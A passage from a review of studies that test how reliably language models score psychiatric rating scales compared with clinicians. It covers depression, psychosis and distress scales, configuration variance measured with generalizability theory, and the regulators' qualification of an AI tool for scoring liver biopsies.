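The published ICCs put the model slightly ahead of the clinicians. However, Chen and colleagues used ICC(3,k), an average-rater ICC. The two raters in the calculation were the model and the clinician, so 0.73 is the reliability of the average of their two scores. A clinic that replaced its clinician with the model would have only the model's score. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula round gives the reliability of one score:

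$$R_1=\frac{R_2}{2-R_2}=\frac{0.73}{1.27}=0.57$$

The correlation of 0.58 supports this result, because a single-rater ICC of consistency cannot exceed the Pearson correlation between the two raters. The ICC of 0.73 therefore could not have been a single-rater figure.

Chen and colleagues chose the average form of the ICC because they expect users to average several model scores for each transcript. Averaging may be a good way to use the model, but an ICC between a model and a clinician does not measure the reliability of repeated model runs.

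Hafkenscheid did not state whether the human ICC of 0.70 is the reliability of a single rater or of two raters' average. If it is for a single rater, the model is well below the clinicians. By the attenuation formula, the model's totals would correlate about 0.69 with the true score and a clinician's 0.84. If it is for the average, one clinician's reliability was 0.70/1.30, or 0.54, and the model is about level, with correlations of about 0.79 for the model and 0.73 for a clinician. Both calculations assume that Hafkenscheid's clinicians would have been equally reliable with Chen and colleagues' patients, which nobody has tested.

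In the open interviews, the model gave an average total of 28, only four points above the lowest possible score and about ten points below the clinicians. The shortfall averages less than half a point across the 24 items, so most of it falls within the one-point tolerance of the concordance figure. The single-rater ICC of 0.27 is not affected by it either.

Chen and colleagues also compared the model with simply repeating the clinician's score from the patient's previous visit. Among 153 patients with at least two visits, repeating the score gave a root mean square error of 7.19 points. The model did worse than this when it read only the latest transcript, and still did worse when it also read the previous one. It did better only when it was also given the previous score, with an error of 6.32 points at best. Much of the model's accuracy in that test may therefore have come from a clinician's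 earlier rating.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmark comes from a single study and recommend that several raters rescore some of the transcripts. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the model's instructions could strongly affect its scores. They consider the 45 patients with three visits too few to show whether the model can detect change.

### Studies with no human benchmark of their own

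*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used interviews from the same research project as Chen and colleagues. It tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the scale the semi-structured interviews were designed for. The models read transcripts of the first 30 minutes of the interviews and scored up to 15 kinds of psychotic symptom.

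The two best models were Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and Qwen3-Next (September 2025), with severity ICCs of 0.74 and 0.77. These figures pool all 15 symptoms, so they partly reflect the models' ability to tell common symptoms from rare ones. For single symptoms, Llama's ICC ranged from 0.86 for hearing things to 0.20 for the false belief that someone is in love with the patient.

The models tended to score mild symptoms too high. Llama flagged 93% of the visits at which patients met the criteria for high risk, but also 42% of the visits at which they did not. In most of the worst errors that two experts reviewed, the models had treated unusual but normal experiences, such as mistrust after a bad experience, as symptoms. Llama's detection rate also varied considerably between hospitals. Either the model or the hospitals' raters could have caused this variation, and a second human rating would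 have helped to show which.

The closest this study comes to a human comparison is a check on a tenth of the model's written summaries. The two experts scored severity from the summaries without reading the interviews. Their scores correlated 0.86 with the original ratings, compared with 0.82 for the model's scores. The experts therefore agreed with the original raters at least as closely as the model did, but their scores were not independent of the model because it had written the summaries.

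For depression, the largest of the eight studies is *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026, April version). It tested 25 open-weight models on 541 MADRS interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. One trained research assistant rated each interview, and that rating was the reference. The best models' total scores differed from it by about 3.6 to 4 points on average, and a January 2025 version of Qwen 2.5 had the smallest error.

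For those results, the model scored each item separately and an ordinary program added up the scores. When the models gave a total directly, the smallest average error was 5.5 points. Clear scoring rules also mattered. With full definitions and examples, an ordinary model did about as well as a version that reasoned before scoring.

Kebe and colleagues call an average error below six points clinically acceptable, a threshold taken from research on how large a change in a patient's score matters. But even with an average error of 3.6 points, roughly one patient in six would get a total more than six points away from the research assistant's if the errors follow a bell curve. In Targum and Catania's trials, two human raters differed by that much for about one patient in fifteen.

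The model's error also looks too large to track one patient over time. If the research assistants had a typical error of 2.4 points, like the raters in those trials, the model's would be about 3.8 points, and only a change of about 11 points would clearly exceed it. That is more than the eight points that the Mirai analysis counted as a meaningful improvement. These comparisons are rough, because the inpatients had a wider range of diagnoses and may have been harder to rate.

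No second rater scored the 541 interviews, so the models' performance cannot be compared directly with agreement between human raters on the same interviews. The research assistants had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on every item during training. This shows that they were competent, but not how often two of them would have disagreed about these patients. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Depression Assessment from Clinical Interviews* concludes that the best models approached established benchmarks for human reliability. However, it reports the same numbers of interviews (541), inpatients (277) and models (25), so it almost certainly uses the same data and should not count as independent support.

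Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, tested a system that gives each item of the HAM-D to a separate copy of a language model. All five authors work at a company called Deliberate Solutions. They tested the system on 204 interviews, 121 from an eating disorder service and 83 from a depression study. They used five models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

The system ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated. Its ICCs of consistency for the HAM-D ranged from 0.79 to 0.84, and its ICCs of absolute agreement from 0.74 to 0.80. Adding detailed scoring conventions, such as ignoring sleep loss with an obvious outside cause, improved agreement for two models, left it unchanged for one and reduced it for two. In their abstract, Vail and colleagues give an absolute agreement of 0.877 with these conventions, but this figure matches none of their detailed results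 for absolute agreement. It matches the Pearson correlation for the model DeepSeek R1, whose absolute agreement was 0.774.

The offsets here seem to have depended on the patients or their raters, so a constant correction that worked in one clinic could be wrong in another. With the added conventions, Gemini's consistency and agreement were close among the eating disorder patients (0.89 and 0.86) but far apart in the depression study (0.84 and 0.60).

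Vail and colleagues also asked a senior rater to rescore the interviews with the largest discrepancies. Summed over these interviews, the system's totals differed from the senior rater's by 22 points, and the original human ratings differed by 26. They describe the system as significantly closer, but a four-point difference over several interviews is weak evidence. At least two people had rated each patient in the eating disorder sample, so Vail and colleagues could have calculated a human benchmark from the same interviews, but they report only that raters had to reach an ICC of 0.8 in training.

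### Comparisons on acted patients

Researchers can use simulated patients to have many clinicians rate the same interview. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, filmed interviews with simulated patients portraying depression, mania and schizophrenia. In the study, 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched the films, and most watched only one. Ten language models read the transcripts. The clinicians and models rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and three expert trainers agreed on the correct answers.

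GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from November 2025, rated 72% of symptoms correctly, compared with 68% for the average clinician. GPT-5.1 did better than about 64% of the clinicians. Its advantage was not statistically significant in any of the three interviews after correction for multiple tests.

Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, with a median of three years in psychiatry. The Central Institute of Mental Health, which led the research, acknowledges in *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* that the sample included too few experienced specialists for a reliable comparison with them.

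Lenz and colleagues also picked GPT-5.1 for the detailed comparison because it had done best on these same three interviews, so luck probably raised its score somewhat. Only three of the ten models beat the average clinician. GPT-5.1's answer was the majority of three runs, and it was wrong for 84 of the 300 ratings, while the clinicians' most common answer was wrong for 69. GPT-5.1 therefore looks as good as a typical junior clinician but worse than a group of them.

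The model might still help as a second opinion. In a simulation, Lenz and colleagues paired clinicians and let the model decide whenever the two disagreed. This gave the right answer more often than picking one clinician's answer at random, by 11 percentage points for the schizophrenia interview and about 25 for the depression and mania interviews. A board-certified clinician was a better tie-breaker than the model for schizophrenia and a slightly worse one for depression and mania.

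In another study with acted patients, the human raters agreed with the script more closely than the model did. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, as used in November 2024, with experienced psychiatric nurses on the 21-item HAM-D. Three nurses wrote and acted ten patients whose intended totals ranged from 2 to 27. Absolute agreement with the scripted total was 0.974 for the model and 0.992 for the nurses.

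Both ICCs are excellent by any set of labels, but the model's error variance was more than three times the nurses'. Because the patients were the same, the errors can be compared by how far each ICC falls below 1. The ten invented patients also differed from one another far more than patients in a trial usually do, which raised both ICCs. If the errors were the same size but the patients' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the ICCs would be about 0.86 for the model and 0.96 for the nurses.

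The gap was clearer on individual items. The nurses matched the script perfectly on 11 of the 21 items, and the model did so on two. The model gave every patient a 0 for weight loss, including those who had lost weight. In several runs it gave a 3 on items with a maximum score of 2, and in ten of its 30 ratings it added up the total incorrectly. Developers can fix the last two problems by rejecting impossible scores and using an ordinary program to calculate the total.

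The nurses had advantages too. They saw the interviews, and the small team that wrote the patients also rated them, although no rater could look up the intended scores. However, Chang and colleagues compared the average of three model runs with a single nurse's rating, which favored the model. The results for single items are also very imprecise because there were only ten patients.

### Comparisons on real patients

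*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, September 2026) is one of the newest comparisons. Three psychiatrists interviewed 101 Korean cancer patients and scored 39 items from 0 to 3 during the interviews. Three language models then scored the transcripts in the summer of 2025. Two of the nine authors work at Genesis Lab, a company in Seoul.

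Absolute agreement with the psychiatrists was 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was slightly below the 0.91 reached by a second psychiatrist who rated 30 of the patients. The comparison is not exact, because Kim and colleagues chose half of those 30 patients for their high distress, and more varied patients would raise the human ICC. They also do not state which form of ICC they used for the second psychiatrist.

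Along with the full transcript, the models received the passage that the first psychiatrist had marked as relevant to each item. Software that had to find the evidence itself might do worse.

Another psychiatrist reviewed the cases in which a model and a psychiatrist disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant, and attributed 39% of GPT-4o's disagreements to ambiguity in what the patient had said. Most of the clear errors came from misapplying the severity thresholds, which the clinicians in Anna's example also did when they disagreed about her concentration.

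The fairest of the eight comparisons is Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*. The scale is a single rating of how ill a patient is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Three psychiatrists and two models used the same rubric to score the same 77 notes about patients with depression. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa for both the psychiatrists and the models.

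The psychiatrists' kappas with one another were 0.77 to 0.78. Kappas between individual psychiatrists and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 across two prompting methods. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025, reached only 0.50 to 0.68. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o matches clinicians, but not that language models in general do.

GPT-4o's highest kappa was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), for agreement with the psychiatrists' average score. The fair comparison is with a psychiatrist outside the panel. If these kappas behave like correlations, a fourth psychiatrist as good as the other three would reach about 0.84 with that average. GPT-4o was therefore about as accurate as another psychiatrist, though the confidence interval means it could be somewhat worse.

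This is good evidence that a model can match psychiatrists at scoring notes, at least in one hospital system, but much weaker evidence that it can measure how ill patients are. The psychiatrist who wrote each note had already decided what to ask, what to record and how to describe it. Any later rater, human or machine, can take the score from a phrase such as "severely depressed". Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely scores from the notes would match those of a psychiatrist who had just seen the patient.

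In the median note, 81% of the text was copied from an earlier note. Agreement was not significantly lower for notes with more copied text, but all the raters saw the same outdated passages and could have made the same mistakes about them. The drop in agreement was clearer for short notes, which had a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.92 for longer ones.

### Were the comparisons fair?

The dates in this table are release dates, except where it gives the date of use.

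| Study | Leading model | Model's result | Human result | Same material? | Same patients? | Same statistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | o3-mini (January 2025) | Single-rater ICC 0.57 | 0.70 or 0.54 | No, different interviews | No | Unknown |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | ICC 0.77 | None for a second interviewer | No | No | No |
| Kebe and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 (January 2025) | Average error 3.6 points | None | No | No | No |
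| Vail and colleagues | Five models (2025) | Absolute agreement 0.74 to 0.80 | None reported | No | No | No |
| Lenz and colleagues | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 72% correct | 68% correct | No, transcript and video | Yes, three acted | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o (used November 2024) | ICC 0.974 | 0.992 | No, transcript and interview | Yes, ten acted | Yes, but the model's scores were averages |
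| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o (used summer 2025) | ICC 0.87 | 0.91 | Unclear | Partly, 30 of 101 | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Kappa 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.78 | Yes, notes | Yes | Yes |

Some differences favour the clinicians. Those who saw a patient's face had information that the models lacked, so matching them from text alone would be a good result for a model. Other differences favour the models, such as averaging their scores, marking the relevant passages for them or choosing the best of ten. These advantages don't cancel predictably, so in most rows, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a fair measure of the gap between clinicians and models.

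The studies show that good models can rank patients by severity roughly as clinicians do. The claim that models match clinicians has narrower support, from tests of one model on 77 notes from one hospital system and two models on three acted interviews. Three interviews are far too few to establish non-inferiority.

The models are also old by the field's standards, and newer ones may do better. Lenz and colleagues' results suggest rapid progress. Given the same definitions, GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, judged 54% of symptoms correctly, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1. But researchers would still have to test a newer model against clinicians on the same patients.

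### What a transcript leaves out

Chen and colleagues' model was more accurate on symptoms that patients report than on symptoms that raters observe, which are mostly missing from a transcript. In Kebe and colleagues' study, the best models' average error was about one point on apparent sadness but less than half a point on appetite. The interviewers had asked patients what other people noticed about their appearance, but the answers evidently did not substitute for seeing the patients.

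Working from sound alone, Targum and Catania's remote raters agreed closely with the site raters on apparent sadness, so tone of voice may have helped them. If so, software that analyses sound could bring automated ratings somewhat closer to clinicians' ratings. Vail and colleagues' system may also lose evidence by filtering out long silences, which can be a sign of depression. It removes them because the transcription program may insert words that nobody said.

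Developers can leave out items that need observation, as Vail and colleagues did with slowness, agitation and one anxiety item. This is better than guessing, but the score no longer covers the full scale. Their system also cannot produce a total for the short HAM-D, because slowness is one of its six core symptoms.

A model that must give a number may treat missing information as a missing symptom. This is probably why Chen and colleagues' model scored the open interviews ten points too low, since nobody had asked about many of the symptoms. Lenz and colleagues let raters answer "not assessable", and GPT-5.1 did so for 17 of 27 ratings that depended on observation. "Not assessable" was never the clinicians' most common answer for those symptoms, as expected, since they had watched the video. A clinic could use the model's "not assessable" answers to decide which items a person should rate.

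A model can also get hints from the interviewer's questions in a transcript. For example, an interviewer who suspects severe insomnia asks more about sleep. In Kebe and colleagues' study, trained raters conducted the interviews, so their questions may reflect the same judgement as the reference scores. Researchers could test for this by removing the interviewer's words and checking whether agreement falls.

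In all eight studies, a person conducted the interview or wrote the note, so the results concern software that scores information a clinician has already obtained from a patient.

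## Whether a machine's score depends on the patient or on its setup

A program can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. When GPT-4o missed weight loss in the acted patients studied by Chang and colleagues, it did so on all three runs.

### Repeating the same answer

Most language models generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often a less likely word appears. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding in the computer's arithmetic or an unannounced update can change an answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to repeat their runs at zero as well.

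The human benchmark for this kind of consistency is low. Chen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.62 between one clinician's BPRS ratings on two occasions, though real changes in the patients may have lowered it. Models' scores are often far more consistent than that without being accurate. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues had three small models estimate anxiety and depression scores from a minute or two of speech by each of 111 people in Scotland. Two of the models, Phi-4 and Gemma 2, gave nearly the same scores on three runs, with ICCs from 0.89 to 0.96, but their scores correlated only 0.38 to 0.56 with the speakers' own questionnaire answers.

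The third model, Llama 3.1, had ICCs of 0.75 and 0.82 with accurate transcripts, but its ICCs fell below 0.40 with automatic transcripts in which about one word in ten was wrong. Even a model's consistency with itself can therefore depend on the accuracy of its input.

A model's ratings can also be repeatable but consistently too high or too low. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 48 possible replies to suicidal people. Each model's repeated ratings correlated strongly (0.98 and 0.99), but each rated about four in five replies as more appropriate than experts did.

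Newer models are not always as consistent. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Xinkai Chen (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash label the severity of depression in 706 Reddit posts, then repeated the test unchanged. When the models reasoned freely before choosing a label, 105 of Claude's labels and 132 of DeepSeek's changed. Each model's weighted kappa with the reference labels moved by only about 0.02, so reporting kappa alone would not have revealed these changes.

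When the models filled in a symptom checklist instead of reasoning freely, and a fixed rule turned the count into a label, only 21 labels changed for one model and 29 for the other. But with cut-offs fitted to other labelled posts, the checklist method missed 49 of the 56 severe posts with either model, while free reasoning missed 41 and 42. The reference labels are also doubtful, since Chen found no depressive content in 13 of 25 posts labelled "severe".

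When software also conducts the interview, its scores can vary from one interview to the next. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a model that interviewed simulated patients and then scored them on a depression questionnaire. Repeated interviews with the same simulated patient gave substantially different totals. The patient was also a language model, and its answers in two sessions contradicted each other on whether it was hard on itself.

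### Changing the configuration

Researchers retest Dr Moss because his judgement may change between occasions. With software, the likely changes are a new model, different instructions, another answer format or a different program to run the model. Stability under those changes is the closer equivalent of intra-rater reliability. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to measure it.

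Suppose many configurations score the same patients. The theory splits the variance of the scores into four parts: differences between patients ($\sigma_p^2$), offsets between configurations ($\sigma_c^2$), differences in how configurations rank the patients ($\sigma_{pc}^2$), and differences between repeated runs ($\sigma_e^2$). The dependability of one score is the patients' share of the total:

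$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{pc}^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

This is essentially ICC(2,1) with configurations in place of clinicians. Leaving out $\sigma_c^2$ gives the equivalent of ICC(3,1), for uses where offsets between configurations do not matter. Unlike an ordinary ICC, the theory can also divide the variance due to configurations among the model, the wording and the answer format, which shows which choice lowers reliability the most.

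Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated scores for 120 short texts by language learners. Three models scored each text with four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. Grouped into the four parts, the variances were:

| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts | 1.09 |
| Configurations ranking texts differently | 0.28 |
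| Offsets between configurations | 0.14 |
| Differences between repeated runs | 0.11 |

Repeated runs of one configuration have a reliability of (1.09 + 0.28)/(1.09 + 0.28 + 0.11), or 0.93. The 0.28 counts toward reliability here because the configuration ranks the texts in the same peculiar way on every run. The dependability of a single score is only 1.09/1.62, or 0.67.

Averaging five runs of one configuration would raise dependability only to 0.71, while averaging single runs of three models would raise it to 0.82. Kishore also built a bias towards longer texts into all the models' scores, which did not show up in the reliability figures or in the models' good agreement with the simulated human raters. Because the data are invented, they show how the method works but not how large these variances are in practice.

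### 880 ways to score one interview

Lin measured the variances in real interviews, in which 189 adults talked with an on-screen animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Each adult had first completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression, each from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen, and 57 of the adults (30%) screened positive.

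Eleven open-weight models then estimated the questionnaire scores from the transcripts. Lin varied everything that somebody setting up such a rater has to choose:

- **Instructions.** There were five versions. One asked the model to complete the questionnaire for the participant, another to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, and a third to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported.
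- **Answer format.** The model answered with digits, with letters from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", or with the same letters in reverse.
- **Input.** The model read either the whole conversation or only the participant's words.
- **Scoring.** The total was a sum of eight item ratings or one overall rating, and there were two ways of turning the model's answer probabilities into a number.

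Together these choices gave 880 configurations. For the variance analysis, Lin used the 330 that summed the item ratings and averaged the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between patients | 10.5% |
| Models scoring patients differently relative to one another | 8.1% |
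| Wording of the instructions | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Other combinations that involve the patient | about 13% |
| Other combinations that do not | about 9% |

The offsets between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 scale points, compared with 1.6 for the stable differences between patients. Switching models could therefore easily change a score by more than the usual difference between two patients.

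The dependability of a score from one configuration was 0.11. If offsets do not count as error, only the parts of the variance that involve the patient remain, and dependability rises only to 10.5/31, or about 0.34. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats, which takes 165 scores per patient, raised it to 0.53.

### Equally accurate raters, different patients

Lin judged accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The configurations' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, and 540 configurations reached at least 0.70. Two configurations drawn at random from those 540 gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants.

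Models with similar AUCs could disagree so often because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, and the ranking stays the same if every score is shifted by the same amount. Typical configurations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive screen, Qwen2.5 7B would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral 7B would flag 80 and miss only one, but 51 of the people it flagged would not have a positive screen.

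Differences in how many people each configuration flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. When Lin made every configuration flag the same number of people, pairs of accurate configurations still disagreed about 18% of participants.

Some setup choices that shifted the scores have no clinical meaning. Reversing the answer letters typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

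### Recalibrating with local patients

A clinic can correct an offset if some of its patients also complete the questionnaire. Lin tested this by drawing 40 participants at random and moving each configuration's cut-off until it flagged about as many of them as had screened positive. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between configurations fell from 40% to 20%. These figures are averages over 200 random draws.

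The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only 30% of participants screened positive, so a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 70% of them. The new cut-offs also found fewer of the positive screens, a median of 56% instead of 83%. Cut-offs that found at least 80% of the positive screens among the 40 found 78% of those in the rest, but with 68% accuracy and 27% disagreement. Recalibration is still clearly worth doing, but a clinic first has to decide whether missed patients or needless referrals are worse.

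Moving a cut-off does not change how a configuration ranks patients, which is why disagreement stayed at about one person in five. The correction also may not suit other patients. Vail and colleagues found that offsets differed between their two samples. When Lin subtracted the average over-rating in the first set of interviews from the scores in a new set, the configurations flagged a median of 23% of people, although 34% had a positive screen.

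The new set contained 86 interviews from the same laboratory, with a fully automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts. Lin fixed the main analysis beforehand and ran it once. Model choice explained 26.2% of the variance, and stable patient differences explained 13.0%. Accurate configurations again disagreed on 40% of people. Recalibration raised accuracy from 59% to 75% and cut disagreement to 21%. Five of the six registered predictions that these interviews could test held. The sixth, that recalibration would at least halve the range in the share of people flagged, failed because the range narrowed only from 100 to 65 percentage points.

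### Warning signs that need no reference scores

A clinic without questionnaire scores might look for problems in the ratings themselves. One common check is internal consistency, or how closely the eight item scores vary together. It was high in Lin's data, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, but was almost unrelated to accuracy across configurations (a correlation of 0.02 with AUC). A model can score all eight symptoms from one overall impression, which makes the scores consistent even if the impression is wrong.

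Agreement across rewordings was much more informative, with a correlation of 0.71 with AUC. Agreement between repeated runs, which Lin calculated from the models' answer probabilities, was also informative, with a correlation of 0.76. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile, because a rater that cannot reproduce its own scores is probably a poor one. Reproducible scores are much weaker evidence that a rater is good, as the results for Phi-4 and Gemma 2 showed.

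Stability was also a poor way to choose among sensible configurations. For each model, Lin picked the configuration whose scores changed least with rewording and compared it with a default that used the questionnaire's own wording and digits. The more stable configuration was more accurate in the new interviews for only five of the 11 models.

### Would larger models do better?

Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the strongest current models are probably much larger. Within the study, larger models ranked people better, but their offsets were no smaller. Even for the largest models, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points across configurations.

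Studies of larger models are somewhat more encouraging. The three commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested had similar ICCs with psychiatrists. Their published error rates imply that each marked 20% to 22% of symptoms as clinically significant, so their offsets at that cut-off must have been similar. The two best models in Zhu and colleagues' study, with 70 and 80 billion parameters, also had nearly equal ICCs. But two models can agree equally well with clinicians and still disagree with each other about particular patients, and neither study reports how often that happened.

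The setup still mattered in Lenz and colleagues' tests. Adding the official symptom definitions to the instructions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70% to 72% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67% to 62% and Qwen3-Next's from 66% to 53%. The tests used only three interviews, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Lin also did not let the models reason before answering, which may have enlarged the offsets. In Xinkai Chen's study, models that gave a label directly rated 47% to 77% of posts as more severe than the reference label. When the two larger models reasoned first, this fell to between 18% and 24% on one set of posts, but only to 54% on another. However, labels given after reasoning were less repeatable than those given directly.

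Another objection is that the 880 configurations include some that no careful clinic would use, such as those with reversed letters. Excluding these reduces disagreement, but less than one might expect. Lin also examined 44 configurations that used digits, summed the items and gave the model either the questionnaire's own instructions or those for a psychiatrist. Their results differed for 31% of people. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 configurations that had an AUC of at least 0.70 and correctly classified at least 70% of people who screened positive and at least 70% of everyone else. But Lin picked those 75 using the same participants' questionnaire answers, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new people.

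No clinicians rated these transcripts, which is the study's most important gap. A dependability of 0.11 is very low, but nobody knows how dependable clinicians would have been with the same interviews, especially without shared training. Lin's study is strong evidence that the choice of small model can affect a score more than the patient does, but it cannot show that software is less dependable than people.

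### One fixed rater, until the next update

A developer could reply that a clinic uses only one of the 880 configurations. If that one has a known offset and agrees well with clinicians, the failures of the others are irrelevant, just as other people's bad ratings don't make Dr Lee a worse rater.

Generalizability theory allows for this reply, because researchers can treat the models as fixed and make claims only about the models they tested. In Kishore's example, this raises the dependability of an average over four wordings and three models from 0.90 to 0.96, because the models' shared peculiarities no longer count as error. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about what those three models would score.

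The reply is right for a clinic that tests its configuration on its own patients and then leaves it unchanged, but not for one that reads that "language models" match psychiatrists and then sets up a different model with its own instructions. The test patients must also be different from those the developer used to choose the configuration. Otherwise, a configuration chosen because it scored best among many will look better than it is.

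A fixed configuration may soon change, because companies update commercial models without notice. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of exam marking, left just one week between its two runs so that both would use the same version of Claude Opus 4.6.

There is little direct evidence of how updating a model changes its symptom scores. *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making* compared Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 on decisions about heart treatment. Their answers correlated at 0.96 on one group of tasks and 0.86 on another. Those correlations are high, but they would not show whether one version consistently scored higher than the other.

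If an update halfway through Anna's treatment makes a program score everyone lower, she will seem to have improved, just as if Dr Moss had taken over from Dr Lee. Human raters usually drift gradually and not all together, whereas an update changes every patient's score on the same day. In a drug trial, the shift would largely cancel between the drug and placebo groups only if both groups had visits spread evenly around the update.

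Lin recommends treating an automated rater as a new instrument, and testing it again, whenever its model, wording, transcription or software changes. Much of this testing can be automated. A clinic can keep a set of recordings with agreed scores and run each new version on them before using it. It can also avoid some unexpected changes by choosing an open-weight model, which it can store unchanged, or a commercial service that lets it select an exact version.

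If the clinic has kept the transcript of Anna's earlier interview, the new version of the software can rescore it within minutes, an advantage clinicians lack. Both of her totals will then come from the same rater.

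## What drug regulators have accepted

The most detailed regulatory test of an automated rater so far involved liver biopsies instead of symptoms. PathAI's AIM-NASH scores scanned slices of liver in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. MASH used to be called NASH, and the tool is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist (PathAI, 2025). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, qualified the software in early 2025, and the FDA did so that December. Qualification means that EMA can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later applications for new drugs, according to *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

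### How pathologists score a biopsy

A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores. Fat and inflammation are scored from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from stage 0 to stage 4, which is cirrhosis. The sum of the first three is the activity score. Many trials admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4 and scarring at stage 2 or 3. After treatment, they count how many patients have less scarring or no longer have the disease.

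Pathologists disagree about these scores much as clinicians disagree about symptoms. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a test in which three specialists looked at the same 160 small pieces of biopsy images and found ballooned cells in 44%, 58% and 69% of the pieces. The specialist with the highest figure counted a type of cell that the other two did not.

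Davison and colleagues (2020), whose results the EMA reviewed, found weighted kappas between pathologists of 0.61 for fat, 0.52 for ballooning, 0.48 for scarring and 0.33 for inflammation. When a pathologist scored the same slides twice, the kappa for inflammation was only 0.23.

### The main comparison

PathAI's final validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy to set the reference rating, and a third broke ties. Eight pathologists also scored the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each one, and six pathologists scored them with AIM-NASH.

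PathAI then used kappa to compare how well assisted pathologists and single unaided pathologists each agreed with the panel. AIM-NASH would pass if the data ruled out the assisted pathologists' kappa being lower by 0.1 or more.

| Feature | Assisted pathologist and panel | Unaided pathologist and panel | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
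| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features and improved agreement on the two that pathologists find hardest. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the same pattern. The FDA (2025) described the basis for its decision more modestly, as evidence that assisted pathologists agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, so the benchmark was human performance.

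The choice of panel may have favoured the software somewhat. PathAI chose the panel's members partly for their earlier work for the company, and the software had learned to score from ten pathologists in the company's network. Training corrected for each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, but not for any habits that all ten shared with the panel. All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

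### Where the margin of 0.1 came from

PathAI gave two reasons for its margin of 0.1. The first is that verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "strong", usually cover bands 0.2 wide, so 0.1 is half a band. The second is that when three pathologists scored the same biopsies, kappa varied between pairs by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. EMA accepted both.

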